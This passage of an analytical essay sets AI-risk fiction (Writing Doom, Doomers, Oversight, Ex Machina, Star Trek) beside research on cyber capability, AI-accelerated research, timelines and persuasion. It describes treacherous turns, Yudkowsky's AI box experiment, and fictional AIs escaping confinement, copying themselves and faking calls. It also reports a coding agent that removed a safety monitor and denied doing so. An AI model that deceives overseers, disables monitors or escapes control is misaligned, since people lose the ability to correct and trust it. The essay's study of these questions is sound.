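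The results from The Last Ones roughly fit this picture. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, about a third more than the next best model, which averaged 16 and never finished. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Success also depends on how much computing a model is allowed to use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the computing budget, with no sign of a plateau. A model that never passes on a small budget may therefore sometimes pass on a large one.

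Between Sol and Astra, success rates on the FrontierCyber suite rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. These are large gains, and the Zero Energy result is not just a quirk of scoring. But a test with only one level of difficulty can make two models look entirely different, when a test with several levels shows that one is considerably better than the other.

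The steady trend is itself geometric, like Skynet's. AISI estimates how long a task a model can do with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was 8 months, and the two newest models at the time of writing had beaten both trends. Doubling every 4.7 months means an increase of about 13% in 25 days and a thousandfold increase in nearly four years. Task length isn't the same as intelligence, so this is only a rough comparison between the film and the measurements.

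The doubling time has also shortened on other measures. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically for software tasks, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt described that year's progress as somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's intelligence explosion needs AI to help build better AI, and the evidence on this from Google and Anthropic conflicted in autumn 2026. The first finding on research risk in Google DeepMind's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that AI brings no significant end-to-end acceleration. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures. DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose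 by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, against 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

By then, AI was writing over 75% of DeepMind's production code. But staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people still chose the research directions and designed the experiments. Writing code was evidently not the main constraint on research.

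Some people at Google describe it differently. As DeepMind published the report, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models already help create their successors. The same Russian article cites a post on X in which the head of DeepMind's self-improvement work describes Argon as part of its own evolution. Neither remark strictly contradicts the report, since AI can help build each new model without making research as a whole measurably faster.

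METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If research as a whole had become 12 times as productive, progress would presumably have sped up by much more than a factor of two, so either the staff overestimate or other parts of the work now limit the pace.

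Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help competitors go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

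This evidence partly supports both sides of the 2008 dispute. Yudkowsky's feedback loop seems to have begun, at least at one company, but power has not so far concentrated in one place. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, says models that anyone can download are only four to six months behind the best ones.

### Forecasts and polls

The METR report had a dramatic effect on forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", a fictional scenario in the form of a forecast, had been making modest changes to its forecasts all year. In April its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the dates hardly moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

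On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep only its AIs than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now inferred from METR's work. They call the METR report their biggest single source of evidence.

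Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters have moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AIs handle much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing. This is a good objection to extrapolating from benchmarks. But Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released enough of it, and Anthropic is where METR found the acceleration, so Naam and METR could both be right.

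In 2018 Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but he now sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and calls such views outliers, even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

Polls of larger groups depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded. AI company staff interviewed for an October 2026 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, to begin in 3 to 12 months. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but even odds that every occupation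 would be automated by 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same. In the 2023 survey of Americans behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, the median forecast for sentient AI, which isn't the same as superintelligence, was five years. Both 2023 surveys are older than every model in AISI's tests, so neither shows what people expect at the end of 2026. In interviews, some people still place an AI disaster 100 to 200 years away.

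These surveys mostly cover when a machine will arrive, while *Terminator 2* shows how quickly one might get out of control after arriving. Nobody seems to have tested whether fiction changes beliefs about either. Eden complains that critics confuse film plots with researchers' arguments, but he cites muddled articles and doesn't measure what audiences believe. An experiment would need to measure beliefs about arrival and takeoff separately, since a viewer could leave *Terminator 2* still thinking superintelligence is a century away but now imagining that it would get out of control within 25 days of arriving.

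## Dramas in which people argue over an AI

*Writing Doom* covers takeoff in one speech, in which Max, the newcomer in the writers' room, gives a short version of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The others take this in and raise something else. Over the whole film, the writers make roughly a dozen objections to the idea that a superintelligence could escape control, and almost all of them get an answer within a few lines.

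The plays *Doomers* (2025) by Matthew Gasda and *Oversight* (2026) by L.B. Deyo also put a group of people in a room to argue about AI. Their characters run a company or a country, so their decisions matter to the plot, whereas the writers in Suzy Shepherd's film only have to decide what happens in season six of their show.

### The writers' room in *Writing Doom*

Jerry, the head writer, wants political drama for grown-ups and thinks a superintelligence would be too easy to defeat. Max thinks it would be impossible to defeat. He is a doctoral student in machine learning who got the job because fans of his fan fiction petitioned for him. Gail, the technology consultant, writes newspaper articles mocking people who fear new inventions. Anders studied international relations. Mimi, the youngest, assumes everyone will die of something anyway.

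Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the main conflict is between Jerry and Max and that the other three are the "battleground". To prepare, she rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror wins over the other eleven. She also connected the argument to something each of the three undecided characters already cares about. Anders, who loves music, reasons that human hearing evolved for practical purposes such as finding a good place to live, but that nobody would give up guitar solos on learning this. Gail makes the same point with contraception, since people know why sex evolved and use condoms anyway.

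In one of its best arguments, the film uses these examples to answer the common objection that a very clever machine would know what its makers meant. The machine might well know, but that wouldn't make it want the same thing.

The audience learns that trainers shape an AI by approving or disapproving of what it does, that nobody understands much of what happens inside one, and that experts disagree about dates (Max mentions 2030 and 2070). The AI itself never acts, though in one game Anders and Gail play the machine and others play the human heroes. Jerry deliberately assigns people to the side they disagree with. The heroes ask the machine to accept new goals, and it refuses. They try to change it by force, but it has already copied itself. They could cut the power, but only if the whole world did so at once, against an enemy nobody can see.

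Jerry complains that the other side keeps winning by saying that the machine is smart, and he wants to hear how it would do these things. Max admits that he doesn't know. He compares the situation to playing Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, where he can predict that he will lose without being able to predict its moves. Shepherd thinks she took the line from a TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

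Max is right that you can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will come about, so Jerry's demand for a full plan is unreasonable. When OpenAI's newest models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, they found a way in that nobody had planted. But people are sure the chess program Stockfish will win because it has a long record of beating them under fixed rules and with equal pieces. A good club player would beat it if it started without its queen and both rooks. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. Max assumes that a struggle for control would be like an even game of chess, but the comparison gives no reason to think so.

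At least one viewer seems to have wanted a better answer and rewrote this scene in a YouTube comment, which Pluimers (2025) copied into a blog post also called *Writing Doom*. In the new version, Max writes a plan on paper and shows it only to Gail, who is horrified, and Jerry then has to stop the plan without seeing it. This version is funnier and makes a better argument, though it still depends on Gail being a good judge.

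Max says some of the best counterarguments in his field are that researchers misunderstand what goals are, or how an AI comes to have them. Jerry asks how goals form in current AI. Max says nobody really knows, and Jerry asks him what his PhD is in again. It's a good joke, but the audience never hears the counterarguments explained.

The podcast's host suggested adding a second expert who disagreed with Max. Shepherd said there wasn't much room, and that plenty of people already say everything is fine. She also worried about including weak counterarguments just for balance. Her way of writing also limited the disagreement. When she didn't understand something, she gave her doubt to a character, then read until she could write a reply. So the objections are mostly those of an intelligent beginner, and they tend to stop where Shepherd was satisfied, though a committed opponent would probably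 have kept going.

After the game, one of the writers says that Western stories train people to think every fight can be won, when sometimes people just lose. Jerry phones the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and make an ordinary AI story. Max suggests setting the season in the present and making it about stopping anyone from building a superintelligence, at least until people know what they are doing. The others discuss a pause, international cooperation and whether someone could build a good superintelligence. Jerry agrees to work on the idea. By then the argument has moved from whether there is a danger to how to prevent it.

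### Would the five-year-old hire the wrong adult?

The longest exchange in the film starts when Jerry says that people could watch the machine and switch it off if it did anything suspicious. Max replies that the machine could pretend to be helpful until it was too powerful to stop, which researchers call a "treacherous turn". Jerry thinks this sounds contrived, so Max asks him to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can try out the applicants, but they all know they are being watched, so a thief will behave as well as an honest person.

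Jerry concedes that this is plausible but says it isn't very likely. Max answers that the child will probably choose *worse* than at random. An honest adult won't let the child have ice cream for dinner every night, while a dishonest one will say that ice cream is good for your teeth. Jerry asks why the child can't keep trying different adults until one works out. Max says that if people build AI into everything, they will have only one chance.

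An AI safety researcher had approved an early draft, but Shepherd added this argument after a second reader told her, about a week before filming, that she had missed the main point and that the rest was interesting but didn't worry him. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had already used a version of the analogy in 2021, with an eight-year-old heir.

The claim that watching won't separate honest applicants from dishonest ones holds if the dishonest ones are capable enough and know they are being watched. Real AI models don't yet meet these conditions, or at least not reliably. For example, OpenAI found out about the coding agent that had removed a safety monitor and denied doing so.

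Hiring only adults who promise ice cream does make the child more likely to choose a dishonest one. But Max says the child is more likely to hire an evil adult than a good one, and that follows only if many applicants are dishonest or almost no honest ones promise ice cream. Suppose all the dishonest applicants promise it and half the honest ones do. If half the applicants are dishonest, two thirds of those who promise ice cream are dishonest. If only one applicant in ten is dishonest, the share rises from 10% to about 18%, and Max would be right only if fewer than one in nine honest adults promised ice cream. The film gives no reason to expect that many dishonest applicants or that few honest ones making the promise, so Jerry's "not very likely" is still a fair reply.

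An AI also differs from a job applicant because its developers shape its character, while the child can only choose among adults whose characters are already formed. Developers may be able to train for honesty, which could make their task easier than the child's. But they train by rewarding answers they like, and a system might learn to say whatever gets approval. Cotra's version separates "sycophants", who only want to please the child, from "schemers", who have plans of their own. The film combines them in one villain, which makes the story clearer but hides the possibility of a machine that flatters people without plotting anything.

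Developers have caught many misbehaving models and carried on. Max's point about having only one chance applies to a machine that is powerful enough to stop people from correcting it by the time they discover the mistake. It's an open question whether practice on weaker systems would prepare them for such a machine.

### *Doomers*

Gasda based *Doomers* loosely on the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back five days later. In the play, the company is called MindMesh and the Altman character is called Seth. The first act takes place in Seth's "war room" on the night of the firing and the second in a board meeting, and the two groups never meet.

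Seth wants his company back and refuses to admit any fault. Kulp (2025) writes in *Sam Altman's brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic* that Myra, modelled on OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, takes his side, while the company's chief ethics officer, Alina, and a Stanford lawyer oppose him. The board includes a jaded investor who thinks AI is only good for pornography, a 25-year-old founder who is taking magic mushrooms, and Eli, a blogger modelled on Yudkowsky, though Yudkowsky was never on OpenAI's board. Gasda told Kulp that he didn't know much about some of the real directors and wanted a wider range of people for a comedy.

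It isn't clear what Seth did in *Doomers*. Kruger (2025), in *West Coast Premiere of 'Doomers' by Matthew Gasda at Pallas Gallery*, writes that Seth abused his colleagues and ignored guard rails. BroadwayWorld's *DOOMERS, Rose Lipman Building* (2025), a review of the London production, says he withheld information about what the chatbot can do, and complains that the audience never gets the details. The reviews may differ partly because the productions did, but a viewer would need to know what Seth did to judge whether the board was right.

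The arguments are mostly familiar. Characters argue that Russia and China will carry on if the West stops, weigh total doom against total liberation, and compare AI to fire and the industrial revolution, as Monaghan (2025) reports in *Doomers records our AI angst*. They also discuss odder possibilities that Gasda heard from AI insiders at a party, such as aliens who protect the planet or an AI so clever that it kills itself.

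Seth answers some objections with jokes. When Alina tells him that he makes it sound as if they are building a genie in a bottle, he asks whether she is against magic powers. Air Mail's *The Ghost in the Machine* calls this a decent retort, but the joke doesn't answer her. She seems worried about whether anyone could control the genie, and he replies as if she doubted that wishes would be nice to have. Seth does this well, and an audience that laughs may not notice that he has changed the subject.

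Eli tells the board a story as if it were an ancient myth. A gardener in Babylon grows a tree of knowledge that breaks through his walls and becomes a forest, until he is just another wanderer in it. Later it turns out that Eli had asked MindMesh's chatbot for the story. The chatbot itself doesn't try to escape or deceive anyone. A real chatbot wrote the story, Claude according to Kulp and ChatGPT according to Air Mail. So the most memorable warning about AI in the second act comes from an AI, although somebody had requested a story on that theme.

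Gasda leaves the dispute unsettled. London Box Office's *DOOMERS at Rose Lipman Building* suggests that the board will probably give in to Seth, as the real board did to Altman. Much of the audience probably knew that Altman had won, so the play didn't need to show Seth winning. Gasda seems to have been less interested in who was right about AI. He told The Free Press that the play is a political drama about who sits on the throne, and that artificial general intelligence is like the ghost in *Hamlet* because it provokes the characters into acting on their own interests.

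### *Oversight*

Deyo's play ran at the Hyde Park Theatre in Austin, Texas, from 30 July to 22 August 2026. It takes place during a secret government hearing and lasts 90 minutes without an interval. Congresswoman Erin Johnston, who chairs the hearing, bans phones and all outside communication. The other characters are the vice president, the secretary of state, a general, a senator, a stenographer and two scientists from the AI company OpenBrain. Kareem Najah, the chief scientist, mumbles and loses his place. His assistant, Cass Ogden, winces while he talks.

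The officials in *OVERSIGHT* think they have come to discuss Russian hypersonic weapons, but that is a cover story. Najah tells them that China is mobilising its economy to win the AI race. According to BroadwayWorld's *OVERSIGHT at Hyde Park Theatre*, he reveals the situation in stages. The company OpenBrain wants military protection for its data centres and priority access to electricity and water. The committee learns only later that OpenBrain's own model is so powerful that it needs containment. Scipione's *Review #3 of 3* adds that this model, Agent-4, has built its successor, Agent-5.

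The company and its models have the same names as those in the "AI 2027" scenario, in which a committee also has to decide what to do about a misaligned Agent-4. In the scenario, Agent-4 has its own goals and people are mainly an obstacle to them, whereas in the play Ogden says that it built a successor out of hatred of mankind. Deyo thus turns something close to the researchers' indifferent machine into the kind of villain that is more common in films.

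The senator distrusts both scientists and rejects all their arguments. The general wants to beat China and explains why computer chips are strategic weapons. The vice president is mostly ignorant and self-serving, but gives a stirring speech in praise of Western civilisation. In *Oversight by The Zahir*, Robinson wonders whether the senator secretly supports China or whether that is a red herring. Once the audience suspects the senator of treachery, it can more easily dismiss his doubts about the evidence, although a traitor could still be right.

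Johnston then breaks her own security rules and makes a video call to Adam Harriman, OpenBrain's owner, who tells the senator that this is war. The picture jumps in ways that viewers of AI-generated video may recognise, and Ogden points out a delay on the line. The call may be a deepfake, though Deyo doesn't confirm it. If it is, an AI has taken part in a hearing on whether to give its maker more resources. This is the only one of the three works in which an AI may be acting during the argument.

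The argument continues after the timer reaches zero. The stenographer, silent until then, has an outburst. The play ends without settling what the committee will do or whether the emergency is real.

### *Seat at the Table* and *Data*

Shepherd made *Seat at the Table* (2026) for people who know fairly little about AI. A girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its main system, Liam, which she imagines as a polite, very clever boy. The company's co-founder says that the latest version, Liam 7, is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control it. Eva's image of Liam as a child makes the machine easier to like and perhaps harder to fear, whereas in *Writing Doom* humanity is the child and the machine is the adult.

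Shepherd said that her early drafts focused on the dangers, and that the film only worked once she added a sense of wonder. She also thinks that AI stories, including her own, can be so gloomy that they discourage people from acting. She wants her next project to make prevention exciting.

Matthew Libby's play *Data*, first staged in Washington in 2024, follows a young programmer at a data company who finds out that it wants to use his algorithm in a government system for judging immigrants. He and his colleagues argue about whether to help, keep quiet or expose it. The play isn't about superintelligence. Everyone agrees that the software will do what it is told, and the trouble is what the government will tell it to do. This makes the play a useful contrast with the other works, where the most frightening possibility is usually that the machine won't obey.

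### How staging tilts the argument

| Work | Who gives the warning | Who resists it | Does the AI act? | How the argument ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* | A doctoral student | The head writer, who knows little about AI | No | The writers choose a story about preventing superintelligence |
| *Doomers* | An ethics officer, then a blogger | The sacked chief executive, and an investor who thinks AI is overrated | It writes a myth | Undecided, though the real chief executive came back |
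| *Oversight* | Two scientists from the company that built the AI | A senator | Perhaps, by faking a video call | The time runs out with the decision still open |

Each of these writers gives the most technical knowledge to a character who thinks the machine is dangerous. Characters who doubt the danger tend to be older, ignorant or cynical. This is partly realistic, since many experts are worried. But a viewer who starts out doubtful has to identify with Jerry, with an investor who thinks about pornography, or with a senator who may be working for China.

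These dramas also lack a likeable, well-informed optimist who expects superintelligence soon and thinks people will probably manage to control it. Seth comes closest, but he is vain and ruthless. Critics disagreed about how likeable he is, even though Sam Hyrkin played him in New York, San Francisco and London. Youngish Perspective's *Doomers* (2025) called him "thoroughly detestable", and the New York Times review, *Doomers Review: Hunkered Down, Debating the Peril and Promise of A.I.* (2025), called him a sociopath without the charm. Kruger, however, found Hyrkin the charismatic centre of the San Francisco production. Anyone who finds Seth charming may also find his case for building AI more convincing, though these reviews can't establish that.

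Gasda does give the other side flaws. Alina worries that people will lose their identities to AI, yet she holds a senior job at an AI company and seems to be sleeping with its lead engineer. She also tells her colleagues about her recurring dreams, one of them sexual. A Youngish Perspective nevertheless found her the most grounded person in the play. Air Mail admired Gasda for not sorting the characters into good and evil.

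In *Oversight*, Ogden affects the audience before she says much. *Review #1 of 3* (Meigs, 2026) describes her wincing, biting her lip and staring at her boss as if willing him to get to the point. Robinson calls her "the very mistress of eyerolling". After sharing her exasperation with the politicians for an hour, the audience will probably be inclined to believe her when she finally explains what the machine wants. But Scipione notes that she isn't objective, because she has fallen in love with the AI's intelligence.

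The egg timer also favours action. Every objection uses up time, so the senator's questions feel like obstruction. Meigs, a former diplomat, says that real officials don't make policy this way, because they have staff, established positions and other agencies to consult. He compares the demand for an immediate decision to the calls from strangers that people learn to distrust. Najah brought the timer, so a suspicious viewer could see it as a sales technique, and Deyo may want viewers to see it that way.

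A play can have an open ending without being neutral. The Free Press says that *Doomers* and two other AI plays don't explain the technology and are written as if the audience agrees the robots are coming. A viewer of *Doomers* can leave undecided about whether Seth should return but still assume that whoever runs MindMesh will control humanity's future. In *Oversight*, even the unanswered questions are frightening, because the committee may be facing a hostile AI, a Chinese attack, a fraud by the company, or some combination of these.

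Shepherd is uneasy about how much power this gives a writer. She told the podcast that making any film with a message feels a bit like propaganda, even when she believes the message, because she could make another film saying the risk from AI is unimportant. Following a reader's advice, she had Max admit that his arguments are fuzzy and that what he fears might not happen. The admission is honest, and it may also make him more persuasive, since he no longer seems like a fanatic.

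### What the critics thought

The reviews show how critics responded, but critics don't represent the public. They see a lot of theatre, and those who review a play about AI may have chosen it out of interest. Nobody seems to have surveyed these audiences before and after a performance.

The most common complaint about *Doomers* was its jargon. A Youngish Perspective's reviewer hoped to understand the industry but struggled to follow the first act, and concluded that "this play was not made for people like me". The London production handed out a glossary, but London Box Office still called the play a talking shop. Kruger agreed viewers who knew the issues would find it easier, but thought everyone else would have a thrilling time anyway. In New York, by contrast, the Times critic thought the arguments were stale for anyone who had followed the subject.

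It is hard to write a debate that both groups will enjoy. Monaghan got round this by treating the play as a historical record of how people talked when they first realised that AI might change everything, so the familiar arguments became the point. Gasda seems to agree. In *Dimes Square playwright Matthew Gasda's latest play explores a crisis in AI*, he told Waite (2025) that audiences are seeing a play about a recent but very distant past.

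Several critics thought the second act was weaker, including the Times, BroadwayWorld in London and PULP's *Sydney Fringe Festival*. BroadwayWorld regretted that the board discusses Seth's motives without facing him. A confrontation would have made each side answer the other. Without one, the play can feel "like one argument played twice", as A Youngish Perspective put it.

Critics also disagreed about whether the characters were convincing as individuals. BroadwayWorld called them vessels for the AI debate and objected to the portrayal of a woman who takes a senior job to make up for not having children. A Youngish Perspective thought that Mei, the young founder, was a caricature of her generation, but Theatrius found the characters distinctive. Kruger praised the dialogue as real conversation "without a hint of artifice", while The Times thought that people in that situation wouldn't say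 such things to one another.

*Oversight* got warmer reviews, mostly from local critics in Austin. Scipione thought it might be this generation's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that helped start the environmental movement. BroadwayWorld enjoyed it but said Deyo sometimes relies on exposition and often moves on just as a discussion gets interesting. Meigs wondered whether it was really a radio play. Robinson complained that characters kept walking in front of the table to make speeches in bad light. McCarrey, who welcomed the play as "a good ol' anti-AI tale", probably already agreed with its view of AI.

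*Writing Doom* has attracted more comments from bloggers and YouTube viewers than from professional critics. *Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a short blog post, recommends it to people of any background because Max doesn't talk like a technician. In one of the comments Pluimers chose, a machine-learning specialist was delighted to hear arguments they had long worried about made with humor. Shepherd concedes that Max lectures a little, especially about the five-year-old, because she added that argument last. The bloggers and commenters had sought out a film about superintelligence and liked it enough to write about it, so their responses are poor evidence about viewers who got bored and stopped watching.

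The playwright Gasda described the clearest change of mind, writing in The Spectator that working on *Doomers* had made it difficult not to become a doomer himself.

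## Dramas in which a person argues with the machine

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015) is organised around a series of numbered interviews. Caleb, a young programmer, wins a week at the remote house of Nathan, who runs the search company where Caleb works. There he learns that he is to test Ava, a robot with a human face and a partly transparent body. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Nathan instead lets Caleb see that Ava is a machine, and wants to know whether he will still think she is conscious.

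Power cuts keep stopping the cameras, and during one of them Ava tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. She asks what will happen to her if she fails the test. Caleb learns that Nathan means to wipe her memory when he builds the next model, so he secretly reprograms the locks to let her out. Nathan then explains that he was really testing whether Ava, a prisoner whose only way out was Caleb, could get Caleb to help her. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house.

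### The AI box

The idea of a machine that talks its way out is older than the film. Yudkowsky describes repeatedly having an argument about AI safety in which someone would suggest keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, with one channel for talking to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. He would answer that an AI far cleverer than people would persuade them to release it. The other person couldn't see how, since they could always say no.

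Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to act out the argument between a confined AI and its human gatekeeper. He would play the AI, the two would type to each other in private for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 if he was still in the box at the end. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean, for $20, that July. Both gatekeepers let him out.

Yudkowsky wrote down the rules afterwards. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count. Neither player may reveal anything except the result. In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says he played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two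 and stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

If the players reported honestly, the wins show that someone who has firmly decided to say no can be talked round. They don't show how often it would happen. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because Yudkowsky picked the first two for their sincere inability to imagine giving in, while the later ones seemed to him merely curious. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

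Secrecy makes the AI box experiments weaker still as evidence. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts private because, he says, people who read one would claim that they would have held out. He is probably right, but without the transcripts nobody can check whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or to one that works only in a game. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The hardcore AI box experiment* thinks the game was trivially easy for any gatekeeper who actually wanted to win.

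I expect a real AI would find it harder to talk its way out in some respects and easier in others. Russell gave up $10 by opening the box, and a real guard would have far more to lose. But a real superintelligence would be much cleverer than Yudkowsky, might have years to talk, and could offer things that people badly want. It's hard to say which difference matters more.

In the box scenario, talking is also the AI's only way out. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 didn't have to persuade anyone, because a configuration error had already connected them to the internet.

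*Escape Experiment*, a French short film shot in 2023 on a budget of about $3,000, takes its premise from Yudkowsky's game. One night, an AI tries to get onto the web, but two people are in her way: the programmer who built her and wants to keep her confined, and a janitor who happens to be there. Yudkowsky's rules mention almost exactly this case. He grants that where security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but he excludes this because he wants to test a determined guard. The janitor seems the more useful character for anyone running a real laboratory to think about.

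The director admitted it was hard to invent a believable way for a superintelligence to outwit its gatekeeper. Max has the same trouble in *Writing Doom* when Jerry asks him for the machine's plan. A writer can't give a character an argument the writer can't think of, so the audience hears a human-level plea and has to imagine a stronger one.

### A machine with rights may still be dangerous

In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a scientist named Maddox wants to take apart the android Data, an officer on the starship *Enterprise*, to learn how to build more like him. Data refuses and tries to resign. Maddox argues that Data can't, because he is the property of Starfleet, the service that employs him. Captain Picard defends Data at a hearing, and the judge, short of staff, orders Data's friend Riker to argue the other side.

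In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "The Measure of a Man", Riker has to argue in court that the android Data is property, and he does it well. He has Data bend a metal bar, takes off his hand and then switches him off. Picard, defending Data, asks the scientist Maddox what makes a being sentient. Maddox lists intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and concedes that Data is intelligent. To show self-awareness, Picard asks Data what he is doing, and Data answers that he is taking part in a hearing about whether he is a person or property. Consciousness is harder to prove, and Picard doesn't try. He points out that Maddox wants to build thousands of androids like Data, and that if the court is wrong to treat them as property, it will have approved slavery. The judge admits that she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, and rules that he has the right to choose.

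The hearing deals with what people owe Data and doesn't consider whether he is safe, although the crew had good reason to wonder. A year earlier, in "Datalore", they had met Lore, a nearly identical android by the same maker, who tried to feed their ship to a creature that eats living things. In "Brothers" (1990), Data's maker triggers a hidden homing signal, and Data hijacks the *Enterprise*, imitating Picard's voice to lock out the crew. This doesn't make the ruling wrong, since a person with a dangerous infection has all the usual rights and may still have to stay in quarantine.

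If a machine has interests, locking it up harms it, and that may justify accepting some risk to others. But its capacity to suffer doesn't make it any less likely to hurt somebody. The judge's ruling also reduces Starfleet's control, because Starfleet can no longer take Data apart without his consent. That loss of control seems acceptable with Data, but it would not be with Colossus.

In *Ex Machina*, Ava's manipulation of Caleb is both evidence that she has a mind and the film's best reason for keeping her locked up. Nathan counts it as proof of a mind because it required self-awareness, imagination and an understanding of Caleb's feelings. He also warns Caleb to ask whether Ava is only pretending to like him. Caleb decides that Ava is a person whom Nathan is about to destroy, and goes straight to opening the locks. He never seriously considers getting help for her from outside while she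 stays confined.

Viewers of *Ex Machina* can also easily assume that Ava is safe to release because Nathan mistreats her. He drinks, bullies and has kept a series of earlier robots prisoner, so letting her go feels like justice, but his cruelty is not evidence that she is safe. *Imagining Artificial Intelligence as Sentient Synthetic Anthropomorphs* (Kidd, 2023) cites the Royal Society's explanation that audiences identify with AI characters because human actors are expressing human emotions. Viewers who sense a person in Ava are responding to Alicia Vikander, the actor who plays her. Absorption in the story probably makes this harder to notice.

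Moritz Rinke's comedy *Sophia oder das Ende der Humanisten* ("Sophia, or the End of the Humanists") opened in Vienna in early 2026 and reached the state theatre in Oldenburg later that year. Wolfgang, a professor of ancient history whose wife has left him, buys an android called Sophia who looks like his wife thirty years younger and agrees with him about everything. His daughter Helena wants to switch Sophia off. Wolfgang wants the android to be more affectionate, and asks Helena's boyfriend Jonas, who studied computing, to install updates. According to Volksstimme's *KI als Traum oder Alptraum*, Jonas gives Sophia free access to the internet, and nobody can control her after that. She gets into people's phones and Wolfgang's bank account, and she no longer goes into standby when told to.

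Wolfgang himself asks for the change that frees Sophia, so she doesn't need a great speech. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Kammerspielen*, Kurier's review of the Vienna production, the more human she becomes, the more the others see her as a threat. In Krone's *Unerträglich perfekt*, Rinke suggests that people might switch off a machine if they noticed it was too perfect, and then wonders what would happen if it hinted that it had weaknesses too.

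The characters also wonder whether Sophia has developed feelings or her program is only imitating them, though the answer doesn't affect Wolfgang's bank account. *Theaterpremiere in Oldenburg*, a scathing review in taz, criticizes the play for quoting such questions from current debates without trying to work on any of them. Kurier's critic, by contrast, thought the Vienna audience was right to cheer. The two were reviewing different productions, but the complaint about the text seems fair if taz describes it accurately.

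### Could talking be enough?

AI can already out-argue expert debaters in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change strangers' minds about British policies by text. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

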